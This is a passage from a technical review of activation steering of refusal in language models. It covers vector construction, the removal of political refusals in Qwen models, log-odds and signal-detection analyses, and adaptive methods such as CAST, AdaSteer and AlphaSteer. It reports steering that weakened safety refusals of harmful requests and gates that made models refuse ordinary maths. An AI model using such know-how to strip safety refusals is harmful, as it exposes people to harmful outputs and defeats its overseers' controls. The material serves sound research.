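So a request with a score of 0.9 counts three times as much as one with 0.3. Cyberey and Evans calculate the answered group's mean in the same way, scale both means to length one, and subtract the answered group's mean from the refused group's.

They choose a layer by how well projections onto its vector track the scores of held-out requests. This test involves no steering, so it could in principle favour a vector that detects refusal well but steers it badly.

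Most of the chosen vectors steered well. Steering towards refusal at full strength raised the average refusal probability on ordinary harmless requests from 0.03 or less to at least 0.93 in six of eight models. The probability reached 0.69 in Yi-1.5-6B and only 0.47 in Llama-2-7B. Steering in the opposite direction weakened refusals of harmful requests in all eight models.

### The ridge correction

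Phrase matching worked poorly on the evasive Chinese models that García-Ferrero and colleagues wanted to steer. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found an extreme case in Qwen3.5-9B, which answered all 16 prompts on sensitive Chinese politics but with the most slanted framing on the paper's scale. Refusal tokens would provide little signal for choosing a vector for that model.

García-Ferrero and colleagues therefore replace the phrase lists with their judge-based score c(x), and treat requests with scores between −0.15 and 0.15 as neutral. They report generating five answers per request with greedy decoding, which should make the answers nearly identical. The score therefore probably reflects repeated grading of one answer more than variety in the model's behaviour.

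Their main change to the vector itself is a ridge correction. Let μ_P be the mean activation for refused requests, μ_N the mean for answered ones, and Σ_N the covariance matrix of the answered group, which records how much its activations vary in each direction. The corrected vector is:

Δ = μ_P − μ_N

ṽ = (Σ_N + λI)⁻¹ Δ

v = ṽ / ‖ṽ‖

The matrix I is the identity, and λ is a small positive constant, here 0.01. The last line scales the vector to length one.

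The correction shrinks Δ along directions in which answered requests vary a lot. Suppose the activations had only two dimensions, and the group means differed by 3 along the first and 1 along the second. The plain difference would point mostly along the first. Suppose also that answered requests have a variance of 9 along the first dimension, perhaps because it tracks subject matter, and 0.25 along the second. The correction adds 0.01 to each variance, then divides 3 by 9.01 and 1 by 0.26, giving 0.33 and 3.85. The corrected vector points almost entirely along the second dimension, where the difference between the groups is larger relative to the variation among answered requests.

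Without λ, the calculation would divide by zero in any direction where the sample of answered requests has no variance. With λ = 0.01, the correction can multiply a difference by at most 100. A very large λ would outweigh the variances and bring back the plain difference.

García-Ferrero's method is related to Fisher's linear discriminant, a classic method for separating two groups. Fisher's method finds the direction with the most variation between groups relative to the variation within them (*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, 2026). García-Ferrero's version uses only the variation within the answered group. If that variation were equal in all directions, the correction would change only the vector's length.

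The strongest variant in their experiments combines the ridge correction with weighted means. It also subtracts a neutral reference point from both means, but the reference point cancels out when one mean is subtracted from the other. It does matter in Cyberey and Evans' version, which rescales the two means before subtracting.

### Choosing the setting that disturbs ordinary answers least

A vector still needs a steering strength and a set of layers. García-Ferrero and colleagues found that steering several layers gently worked better than a single large push. At each chosen layer they update the activation at every token position:

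h ← h + α s v

The scale s matches the vector to the model's activations. For positive α, s is the 95th percentile of the projections of refused validation requests, divided by the 95th percentile of their scores. If those percentiles were 12 and 1, s would be 12, and α = 1 would add about as much refusal as the most strongly refused requests already have. A similar calculation on answered requests gives s for negative α.

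The method ranks layers by how well their projections track the judge's scores, then tries different numbers of top-ranked layers and different values of α. For each setting g, it measures two things:

- The reduction in refusal: the average fall in c(x) on validation requests that the model tends to refuse.
- The disturbance: L_g = average of |s_g(x) − s_0(x)| over 128 conversations that the model answers normally. Here s_0(x) is the average log-probability per token of the existing answer without steering, and s_g(x) is the same average with it.

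Among the settings that reach a target reduction, the method chooses the one with the smallest L_g, the disturbance to ordinary answers. If steering lowered the typical probability of a token in an ordinary answer from 0.82 to 0.78, L_g would be about 0.05. Measuring L_g doesn't require generating new text, because the model only scores existing answers.

This reverses the logic of the 2024 procedure, which capped the disturbance and then looked for the largest effect. It also measures the disturbance over whole answers instead of first tokens, with the steering switched on. However, neither measurement covers harmful requests, so the rule could select a setting that weakens safety refusals along with political ones.

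### Results on political refusals

In their main experiments, García-Ferrero and colleagues steered Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model with 80 billion parameters. They built vectors from two datasets. The first contrasted 579 sensitive questions about Chinese politics with 562 general questions about China. The second, an extended set, had 1,497 sensitive questions and 3,712 other prompts, including mathematics, code and everyday conversation.

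They tested political refusals on 340 separate questions and safety refusals on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests. MMLU-Pro engineering, a multiple-choice exam, was one of six tests of ability. All figures are percentages:

| Data | Method | Political refusals | JailbreakBench refusals | MMLU-Pro engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No steering | 92.35 | 99 | 76.88 |
| China only | Plain difference | 33.24 | 81 | 72.55 |
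| China only | Ridge | 27.06 | 82 | 71.52 |
| China only | Weighted | 55.00 | 91 | 74.92 |
| China only | Weighted and ridge | 47.35 | 90 | 73.37 |
| Extended | Plain difference | 58.82 | 92 | 74.72 |
| Extended | Ridge | 67.07 | 86.87 | 70.79 |
| Extended | Weighted | 33.73 | 84 | 71.41 |
| Extended | Weighted and ridge | 23.82 | 99 | 67.70 |

The main result is in the last row, where political refusals fell from 92.35% to 23.82% while the model still refused 99% of the JailbreakBench requests. Every other vector lowered the safety refusal rate by at least 7 percentage points.

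The same row has the largest loss on the engineering exam, from 76.88% to 67.70%. Scores on grade-school mathematics and following instructions barely changed, while programming fell by about 2 points and philosophy by about 3. The disturbance measure evidently did not capture the engineering loss, perhaps because the probability of existing answers poorly predicts whether a model can still solve hard problems.

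On the extended data, the ridge correction helped the weighted vector but hurt the plain one, so the table doesn't show that the correction is better in general. The selection rule also picked a separate setting for each vector, so the rows differ in more than the vector. The winning vector acted on 16 layers with α = −0.15, while the ridge vector without weights acted on 4 layers with α = −2. García-Ferrero and colleagues attribute the success of weighting on the extended data to better neutral reference points. That explanation seems incomplete for the winning vector, since the reference point cancels out of Δ in their formula.

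The winning vector's 23.82% refusal rate may also be too low. García-Ferrero and colleagues considered 30–40% a reasonable target because some of the test questions involve incitement or acts with severe legal consequences, so by their own standard the vector may have removed some refusals worth keeping. The same judge model supplied the scores for building the vectors and for the final test, which could make the results look better than they are. The study also didn't check whether the new answers were true.

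The same method and data preserved safety refusals much less well on two models with 4 billion parameters. On the reasoning model, political refusals fell from 81.47% to 34.71%, but JailbreakBench refusals also fell, from 98% to 78%. On the ordinary chat model, political refusals fell from 89.12% to 32.65%, and JailbreakBench refusals fell from 99% to 55%.

García-Ferrero and colleagues suspect that small models represent all refusals similarly, while the 80B model has separate directions for different kinds. The comparison can't confirm this, because the large model also has a different architecture, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. But it does show that the same method of building a vector can preserve safety refusals in one model and remove nearly half of them in another.

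In the last experiment, García-Ferrero and colleagues applied the chosen vector in reverse, with a positive α, to make the 80B model avoid politics. An operator might want this for a customer-service assistant. The model already refused 25% of a set of questions about world politics, such as whether Britain's National Health Service is collapsing. Steering raised this to nearly 50% with little effect on 100 general requests, and to 72% with a modest rise in general refusals. When they pushed political refusals towards 100%, the model refused most of the general requests too. They suggest that a robust version would need more carefully chosen training data or a gate that switches the vector on only for political requests.

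## How steering strength changes the margin

García-Ferrero and colleagues found their steering strengths by trying several values of α and measuring the effect of each. In a simple model that predicts the general shape of such results, each unit of α adds a fixed amount to the margin, so the probability of refusal rises along an S-shaped curve.

### The log-odds model

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, derive the model from two assumptions. Applied to refusal, the first is that an activation h is a sum of nearly perpendicular directions, one for each concept:

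h = βd + (the directions of other concepts)

Here d is the refusal direction, and β is the amount of it in h. The second assumption is that a linear classifier pointing along d can read the log-odds of refusal from h:

M = log [ P / (1 − P) ] = d · h + b = β‖d‖² + b

The other directions drop out because their dot products with d are close to zero, and b is a constant. Steering replaces h with h + αd, which raises β by α and M by α‖d‖². If k stands for this slope, then:

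M(α) = M(0) + kα

P(α) = 1 / (1 + exp(−M(α)))

A real steering vector is only an estimate of d, so Bigelow and colleagues fit k to the model's behavior instead of calculating it from the vector's length.

They also interpret the formula in Bayesian terms, with the log-odds as the sum of a prior preference and the evidence in the prompt. Steering changes only the prior, so it adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the prompt contains. Examples of a behavior in the prompt count as evidence, so their effect adds to that of steering.

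Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B by asking whether it would say statements typical of a persona, such as a narcissist. They varied α and the number of example answers in the prompt. The fitted model's predictions for held-out steering strengths correlated with the measured probabilities at 0.98 on average across five personas. The S-curve held for α between −3 and 3 in three personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 in the other two. Steering typically worked at only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect on some models, including phi-4-mini. None of these experiments involved refusal, so they support the model of refusal only indirectly.

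An earlier theoretical paper, *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024), proved a lower bound of the same shape on the steered behavior. The bound uses the tanh function, which is the S-curve stretched to run from −1 to 1. An error term that grows exponentially with steering strength weakens the bound, so the bound guarantees little when steering is strong.

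### A worked example

Suppose that the slope k is 2. The model then gives these refusal probabilities for three requests:

| Margin without steering | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 (clearly answered) | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| −1 (borderline) | 27% | 73% | 95% | 99% |
| 3 (clearly refused) | 95% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Each unit of α adds k = 2 to every margin, which multiplies the odds of refusal by e², or about 7.4. The effect on the probability of refusal depends on the starting margin. The first unit adds 46 percentage points for the borderline request but only 10 for the clearly answered one. The curve is steepest at a probability of 50%, where its slope is k/4. A request reaches that point at α = −M(0)/k, which is 0.5 for the borderline request and 2 for the clearly answered one.

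Averages over many requests can hide this. If half the requests in a test set were like the first and half like the second, the refusal rate would be 14% without steering and 43% at α = 1, but no single request would have a refusal probability near 43%. The log-odds of the average rate would rise by only about 1.5 per unit of α, compared with 2 for each request. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their model to averages, so their slopes may understate the effect on individual prompts.

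The slope also differs between models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) added refusal directions to prompts that the models otherwise accepted. Refusals increased most in Llama models, moderately in Qwen models and least in Gemma models.

### Why some refusal words become less likely

The S-curve describes refusal as a whole, but individual tokens can behave differently. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove how next-token probabilities change in a simplified language model, in which a single linear step turns the activation into logits. The proof needs strong assumptions:

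- The model has learned the probabilities in its training data exactly.
- Each concept is a separate set of tokens, and each context contains tokens from one concept only.
- A token is more probable after a context of its own concept than after any other.

The steering vector is a difference in means between contexts that express the target concept and contexts that don't. Under these assumptions, the steered probability of token t is:

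p_t(α) = p_t exp(α g_t) / Σ_j p_j exp(α g_j)

The gain g_t is token t's average log-probability after the target contexts minus its average after the other contexts. As the steering strength α increases, a token's probability rises as long as its gain is above the average gain of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. But steering keeps moving probability to tokens with high gains, so this average also rises. Most tokens therefore become more likely up to some value of α and less likely after it. Only the tokens with the highest gain keep becoming more likely.

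Take a made-up request with three possible first tokens:

| First token | Gain | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0 | 90.0% | 47.5% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| "As" | 2 | 8.0% | 31.2% | 32.8% | 16.5% |
| "I" | 3 | 2.0% | 21.2% | 60.5% | 83.0% |

With both "I" and "As" as refusal tokens, the refusal metric rises from −2.2 to 0.1, 2.6 and 5.4 as steering strength increases. The increases grow slightly, from 2.3 to 2.7, because the two refusal tokens have different gains. The margin between two single tokens would be exactly linear in steering strength, with a slope equal to the difference between their gains. Tracking only "As" would wrongly suggest that refusal peaks and then declines.

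Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that the target concept's total probability always rises with α, roughly along an S-curve. For small α, steering raises the model's prediction error on its training data in proportion to α², so doubling α quadruples the increase. The proof assumes that the unsteered model already predicts this data perfectly, so some increase is inevitable.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues then checked the results on eleven real models and twelve concepts, such as joy, evil and coding. The rise and fall in individual tokens' probabilities appeared across models. The share of replies that expressed the concept mostly followed an S-curve, except in some cases where punctuation marks became the most likely tokens and the text became incoherent.

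### Steering as a moving threshold

If steering adds the same amount, kα, to every request's margin, it can't change how the requests rank by margin. A harmful request with a lower margin than a harmless one still has a lower margin at every α. If a model refuses whenever the margin is above zero, then with steering it refuses whenever the original margin is above −kα, so changing α only moves the threshold.

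Signal detection theory has separate measures for the threshold and for how well a model tells two groups apart. Let H be the refusal rate on harmful requests and F the rate on harmless ones. The function z turns a rate into the matching point on a standard normal curve. In the notation of *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), the two measures are:

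d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means a greater overall tendency to refuse. Suppose that harmful requests have an average margin of 2 and harmless ones an average of −4, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. If k is 2, steering has these effects:

| α | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
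|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 2% | 3 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 93% | 7% | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 98% | 16% | 3 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 99.9% | 50% | 3 | −1.5 |

Moving the threshold can still be worthwhile. If both errors matter equally, α = 0.5 is better than no steering because it lowers the average error rate from 9% to 7%. At α = 1, the average is 9% again.

Depending on the mix of requests in a test, shifting the margin can raise accuracy even if the model gets no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of steering in a model that assesses building damage from images, warns that a lower threshold can raise accuracy on a test with many positive cases even if discrimination gets worse. In the example above, accuracy on a test with 900 harmful and 100 harmless requests would rise from 85% to 96% between α = 0 and α = 1, although d′ stays at 3.

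Experiments on a different decision, whether to use a tool, provide evidence that real steering mostly moves a threshold. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) steered five open models towards acting and tested them on 600 examples, half of which called for a tool. Steering raised Mistral-Small-24B's tool use from 37% to 55% of the examples and lowered its criterion c from 0.39 to −0.13, while its accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points. In four of the five models, steering produced more correct tool calls but also more unnecessary ones.

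The method favours this result to some extent, because Dong and colleagues considered only strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value. Their comparison with a much cruder intervention is stronger evidence. On tests with a fixed answer token such as "Yes", they added a constant to that token's logit, which can't improve a model's understanding of the question, and this worked as well as steering in 19 of 20 cases.

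The direction of the shift also has to suit the task. On five tests, Dong and colleagues steered the models towards acting, and balanced accuracy fell in 12 of the 25 combinations of model and test. When they used 50 labelled examples per test to choose the direction and strength, it fell in only one.

Other interventions can also move the refusal threshold. The study of system prompts found that these prompts change c more than d′, and *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a blank image shifts the threshold.

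### When requests respond differently

The threshold argument fails if the slope k varies between requests. Some variation is likely, because the later layers aren't linear.

Whether this variation helps depends on how the slope relates to harm. In the example with d′ = 3, if harmful requests had a slope of 3 and harmless ones a slope of 1, steering with α = 1 would widen the gap between the group averages from 6 to 8 and raise d′ to 4. If the slopes were swapped, d′ would fall to 2. If they varied at random within each group, with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, the margins would spread out and d′ would fall to about 2.1. Joad and colleagues found that refusal of both harmful and harmless requests rises with α, at a rate that depends on the steering direction.

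Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured how much the slope varies from one input to the next. They used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's persona or attitudes. Each question had one option that showed the target behavior and one that didn't. They subtracted the logit of the option without the behavior from the logit of the option with it, at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. Plotting this difference against strength gives a propensity curve, and the slope of the line that best fits it is the "steerability". Researchers still use this measure, for example in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026).

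In several datasets, almost half of the inputs had a negative slope, so steering towards a behavior made it less likely for those inputs. Tan and colleagues traced part of the problem to the answer format. The slope often depended on whether the target option was labeled A or B, even though the data used to build the vectors contained both labels equally often. The vectors probably captured something about the format as well as the behavior.

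*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) later found the same problem. Between 29% and 43% of samples moved the wrong way, depending on the type of prompt used to build the vector, yet the average moved the right way for every prompt type. Averages can therefore be misleading. For example, if 60% of requests had a slope of 3 and 40% had a slope of −1, the average slope would be 1.4. Tuning the strength to the prompt doesn't completely remove the problem. Becker, Chu and Lao (2026) did this in *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* and improved the logit difference on just over 77% of prompts.

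Reversed responses seem to be much rarer for refusal, at least on harmless requests. The vectors that Cheng and colleagues selected made three small models refuse at least 97% of the harmless test requests, so steering at that strength can have failed or had the reverse effect on at most 3% of them. Refusal vectors also usually come from ordinary requests without lettered options, which rules out the format bias that Tan and colleagues found.

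### What happens when steering is too strong

A straight line would let the margin grow without limit, but in practice it levels off. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured a whole-response margin for psychopathy, power-seeking and ten other concepts in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. As the strength grew, the margin first changed almost linearly, then bent and finally flattened. They describe this with a modified formula:

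M(α) = (kα + β) · D(α) + b

The factor D(α) is at most 1 and shrinks as steering pushes the activation away from the region the model normally uses. The terms β and b are constant for a given request. Suppose that k = 2, β = −4, b = 0 and D(α) = 1 / (1 + α²/25). At α = 3 the margin is 1.5, close to the linear model's 2. It peaks at about 3.4 near α = 7 and falls to 2.1 by α = 20, where the linear model would give 36.

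The formula explained more than 95% of the variation in most experiments. However, it has nine adjustable parameters when it covers both steering directions, so a close fit is only weak evidence for the explanation based on unusual activations.

Xu and colleagues also tracked the combined probability of the two replies in each pair relative to all other text. This probability was generally highest near α = 0 and fell in both directions. The two-set margin can stay the same during such a fall because it leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. For example, if the probability of refusal openings drops from 60% to 0.6% and that of compliance openings drops from 3% to 0.03%, the margin stays at 3.0.

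The model normalises the residual stream before calculating the logits, which removes most of the information about the stream's overall size. At extreme strengths, αv is much larger than everything else in the stream, so only the direction of v is left. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits then approach fixed values that are the same for every prompt. Harmful and harmless requests would therefore have the same margin, and d′ would be zero.

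Steering too strongly can weaken the behavior it is meant to produce. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviors, including personality traits, personas and formatting styles, at strengths from 1 to 20. A judge model scored how clearly each reply showed the behavior. For most behaviors, the scores peaked at low or moderate strengths and then fell, but for a minority, mostly formatting styles, they kept rising. Coherence and relevance fell as strength increased and approached zero at the highest strengths.

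The peak also depended on the data used to build the vector. For a vegan persona, Bas and Novak found that vectors built from more examples worked at higher strengths before quality collapsed. The safe value of α therefore varies, even for one model and one behavior.

Measured refusal could rise and then fall as steering strength increases simply because some replies collapse into repetition and so contain no refusal. *Look Before You Steer* (2026), which amplified refusal-related features inside models at strengths up to 20, therefore discards replies that have fewer than five tokens, repeat a token more than 15 times in a row, or are extremely improbable under the unsteered model. Without such a filter, a fall in refusals could mean either more answers or more gibberish.

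### How the added vector reaches the output

Cheng and colleagues traced the path of a refusal vector through Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They treated each model as a network of connections from each module's output to the inputs of later modules. They estimated how much each connection contributed to the steering effect, kept the steered values on the most important ones and reset the rest. 8% to 11% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the effect on the logits, averaged over the positions where the steered and unsteered models would choose different tokens.

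Attention modules have two jobs. Their scores determine how much each position reads from earlier positions, and their values determine what information it receives. Cheng and colleagues blocked the vector's influence on each of these, and on the MLP modules, while steering the models to refuse 100 harmless requests:

| Intervention during steering | Gemma refusals | Llama refusals | Qwen refusals |
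|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| Attention scores frozen | 97% | 86% | 93% |
| Attention values frozen | 43% | 1% | 51% |
| Vector removed from the input to attention values | 65% | 11% | 81% |
| Vector removed from the input to MLP modules | 71% | 47% | 38% |

Freezing the scores had little effect, so steering doesn't depend much on changing which tokens the model attends to. The arithmetic of attention suggests why. An attention head adds up the values x_j from different positions with weights a_j that sum to 1. If steering adds the same vector s to every value, then:

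Σ_j a_j (x_j + s) = Σ_j a_j x_j + s

The added vector s passes through in full, whatever the weights are. In a real model, normalisation scales s differently at each position, but its direction stays the same for every request. This may be partly why a constant shift in the margin is a reasonable first approximation.

Attention also changes the vector into a form closer to words. In Gemma, the contribution of one attention head corresponded to words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding", even for a trained steering vector that corresponded to no relevant words. That vector is an exception to the pattern in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), which found that vectors generally steer well when they point directly towards the output vectors of the target words. Across five models, scores on the paper's test of this alignment had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 with how well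 different concepts could be steered.

The MLP modules are less well understood. They apply a non-linear function, so their response to the same added vector can differ between requests. Much of the steering effect depends on them, since removing the vector from their inputs reduced Qwen's refusals from 98% to 38%. Cheng and colleagues didn't examine how the MLPs process the vector, so it isn't clear how much of the variation between requests comes from them.

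## Adapting the strength to each request

A constant steering strength adds roughly the same amount to every margin, so it mostly moves the refusal threshold. To better separate harmful requests from harmless ones, steering has to change some requests' margins more than others. Several methods therefore set the strength for each request based on a measurement of its activations.

### An on-off gate

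Conditional Activation Steering (CAST) combines a fixed steering strength with a gate. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, define it as:

h ← h + f · αv

f = 1 if sim(h, proj_c h) > θ, and 0 otherwise

Here v is an ordinary steering vector, c is a "condition vector" that represents harmful requests, and proj_c h is the part of the activation h that lies along c. sim is cosine similarity, which here equals |c · h| / (‖c‖ ‖h‖), so it measures how closely h lines up with c in either direction. Harmful requests may score higher or lower than harmless ones, depending on the layer. A search over the training prompts therefore picks the layer, the threshold θ and the direction of the comparison. For Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, the gate opened when the similarity at layer 7 was below 0.048.

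To compute c, Lee and colleagues contrasted 4,050 harmful prompts with 4,050 harmless ones. To compute v, they attached typical refusals and typical answers to the same 100 harmless instructions and contrasted the activations. Using different data for each vector separates detecting harm from producing a refusal, which a plain difference in means does not do.

CAST raised Hermes 2 Pro's refusal rate from 19.3% to 83.3% on 450 harmful prompts, but only from 1.0% to 2.4% on 500 harmless ones. Lee and colleagues also built gates for single topics. They made a model refuse everything outside one topic by reversing the comparison. This worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, because hate speech differs more in meaning from the other topics they tested.

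Harmless requests unlike the training prompts can open the gate by accident. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested CAST on three models with two sets of maths problems. The models scored between 44% and 96% without CAST but 0% on both sets with it, apparently because the gate opened and they refused to do the maths. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found nearly the same drop in two models.

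A third comparison found little damage. Jiang, Ou and colleagues (2025) report in *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy* that CAST lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on competition maths from 31.8% to 30.6%. CAST also made the model answer more harmless requests in their tests, so they probably set it up to reduce refusal. If the gate opened on a maths problem, it would then push the model towards answering, which does little harm.

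### Calculating the smallest sufficient push

A switch gives the same push to a request that is almost refused and one that is nowhere near it. If a probe reads the log-odds of refusal from the activations, simple algebra gives the push each request needs. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, use a formula called the GCAV rule, which works for any concept that a linear probe can detect. The probe's log-odds are:

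g(h) = ω · h + b

The steering vector is the probe's weight vector scaled to length one, v = ω / ‖ω‖. Each unit of α then adds ‖ω‖ to the log-odds:

g(h + αv) = g(h) + α‖ω‖

Let p₀ be the target probability and g₀ = log [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] the matching log-odds. The smallest push that reaches the target is:

α = max { 0, (g₀ − g(h)) / ‖ω‖ }

Suppose that the probe's log-odds are −1, the target probability is 0.9 and the weight vector has a length of 0.5. The target log-odds are 2.2, so α = (2.2 + 1) / 0.5, or about 6.4. Other requests need different amounts:

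| Log-odds before steering | α | Log-odds after steering |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 12.4 | 2.2 |
| −1 | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |

When the rule sets the strength from a refusal probe, it pushes hardest on the requests that the model is least inclined to refuse, most of which are harmless. If an operator applied the rule to every request, the model would refuse them all, so a separate test has to select which requests to steer.

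The value of α also depends on how the researcher trained the probe. Doubling both ω and b leaves every classification unchanged, but in the example it changes the log-odds from −1 to −2 and the length of ω from 0.5 to 1, so α falls from 6.4 to 4.2. Gao and colleagues penalise large weights during training, and the strength of this penalty affects the length of ω and hence α.

The formula is exact for the probe's output, but that output may be wrong. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best-layer probes correctly classified 99.5% of test items in a dataset about cities but only 77.0% in HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset. Average accuracy across six models and six datasets was 86.6%. Later layers also transform the activation after the push, so a probe log-odds of 2.2 doesn't guarantee a refusal metric of 2.2.

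### Limiting the push by distance

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, limit the push by the distance to activations they have already observed. Their method is for models that accept images and video. It uses a refusal direction d of length one, built from text requests alone, and two reference points: the average activations of refused and of accepted text requests. If r is the distance from h to the nearer reference point, the update is in effect:

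h ← h + r d if h · d > 0, and no change otherwise

D'Incà and colleagues call the sphere of radius r around h a trust region. They reason that a push within this distance is less likely to move the activation to a point where the model behaves unpredictably. The published formula includes the size of the projection h · d but also divides by it, so only the projection's sign matters.

The sign was a poor detector for raw image activations, because those of safe and unsafe images alike lined up with the text-based refusal direction. When D'Incà and colleagues steered along this direction at one layer of Gemma 3 with a fixed multiplier, the model refused 96.4% of safe images. They corrected this by subtracting the average activation for randomly coloured images, which contain nothing safe or unsafe. The full method, with this correction, increased refusals on a test of adversarial videos by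 a reported 59.4% on Qwen3-VL.

### Two measurements for one push

A refusal probe gives low readings both for harmless requests and for harmful ones that the model is about to answer. AdaSteer adds a second measurement to tell them apart. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, compute two differences in means:

d_R = μ(harmful, refused) − μ(harmful, answered)

d_H = μ(harmless, answered) − μ(harmful, answered)

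All the requests behind d_R are harmful, so it mainly reflects refusal. The model answered all the requests behind d_H, so it mainly reflects harm. Let p_R and p_H be a request's positions along these directions, measured from the average harmful request that the model answered. Two straight lines turn the positions into strengths:

λ_r = w_r p_R + b_r

λ_c = w_c p_H + b_c

h ← h + λ_r v_R + λ_c v_H

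To fit the first line, Zhao and colleagues took harmful requests that the model had answered and recorded how strongly they had to steer the model before it refused each one. For the second, they took harmless requests that the model had refused and recorded how strongly they had to steer it before it answered.

The vector v_R is d_R itself, and v_H is the projection of d_H onto d_R. Both lie on the same line, so AdaSteer amounts to a single push along the refusal direction. The second measurement reduces or reverses that push for harmless requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the average λ_r was 0.08 both for one kind of adversarial prompt and for the safe prompts of XSTest, but the average λ_c was 0.01 for the adversarial prompts and 0.32 for the safe ones.

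AdaSteer raised the rate at which this model withstood adversarial prompts, across seven kinds, from 38.1% to 91.9%. Compliance with harmless test prompts also rose, from 94.4% to 97.9%. Without the second term, the model withstood about as many attacks, but compliance fell to 74.4%. When Zhao and colleagues replaced v_H with a reversed refusal vector, compliance was 95.2%, which fits the observation that the two vectors lie on one line.

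Methods such as AdaSteer, which set the steering strength using straight lines fitted to safety prompts, can give bad strengths on other kinds of prompts. Kwon and colleagues found that AdaSteer reduced Qwen2.5-7B's score on grade-school maths from 82.9% to 7.4%. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell only from 74.6% to 71.8%.

### A learned map that leaves harmless activations alone

AlphaSteer multiplies the activation by a learned matrix Δ to get the steering vector:

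h ← h + λΔh

Sheng and colleagues look for a matrix for which Δh is close to zero on harmless requests and close to the refusal vector r on harmful ones. They find it in three steps:

1. They collect the activations of many harmless requests as the columns of a matrix H and find the directions along which these activations have almost no component. These directions approximately span the null space of H.
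2. They build a matrix P that keeps only the part of an activation along these directions. For the harmless requests in the sample, Ph is almost zero.
3. They use regularised linear regression to find a matrix that turns Ph into r for harmful requests. The product of this matrix and P is Δ.

Suppose activations have two dimensions, all harmless requests lie along the first, such as (5, 0), and a typical harmful request is at (3, 2). P keeps only the second coordinate. If the regression multiplies that coordinate by 0.5 and then by the refusal vector r, the harmful request gets all of r, the harmless one gets none, and a request at (4, 1) gets half.

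The full method has the same structure because its target is the same vector r for every harmful request. The solution therefore always has the form Δ = r wᵀ for some vector w. Then Δh = (w · h) r, so AlphaSteer steers along the refusal vector with a strength set by w · h. AdaSteer also uses a linear detector to set the strength, but its detector uses two directions chosen in advance, while AlphaSteer's can use any direction in which the activations of the sampled harmless requests have no component.

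In Sheng and colleagues' tests, adding r to every request made Llama-3.1-8B resist all the adversarial prompts, but the model then complied with only 4.0% of XSTest's safe prompts. Without steering, it resisted 48.0% of the adversarial prompts and complied with 92.4% of the safe ones. AlphaSteer raised resistance to 91.9% while compliance with the safe prompts was 91.2%, and the model's maths scores didn't fall.

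The constraint protects only harmless requests that resemble the sample. Other harmless requests may extend into directions that the sample left empty, and Δh is then no longer close to zero. This may explain why Mistral-7B's score on the general-knowledge exam MMLU fell from 62.0% to 51.7% with AlphaSteer in *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026).

### A gradient step on a learned energy function

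In all the methods so far, the direction of the push is fixed at each layer. Jiang and colleagues let the direction vary too. They train a small neural network that assigns each activation h a number E(h), called its energy, and steer towards lower energy:

h ← h − η∇E(h)

The gradient ∇E(h) is the direction in which the energy rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. If E were linear, the gradient would be the same everywhere and the method would add the same vector to every activation. When E is curved, the method can push two activations in different directions, and it barely moves an activation in a region where E is nearly flat.

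The training data consists of activations from every token of the model's replies. Helpful answers to harmless requests and refusals of harmful ones count as good. False refusals and harmful compliance count as bad. For each good activation h₊ and a set of bad ones h₁, ..., h_N, training minimises:

L = log [ 1 + Σ_i exp( (E(h₊) − E(h_i)) / τ ) ]

The constant τ controls how sharply the loss responds to energy differences. With τ = 1 and one bad activation, the loss is 0.69 if the two energies are equal and 0.13 if the bad activation's energy is higher by 2. Minimising the loss therefore gives false refusals higher energy than appropriate replies.

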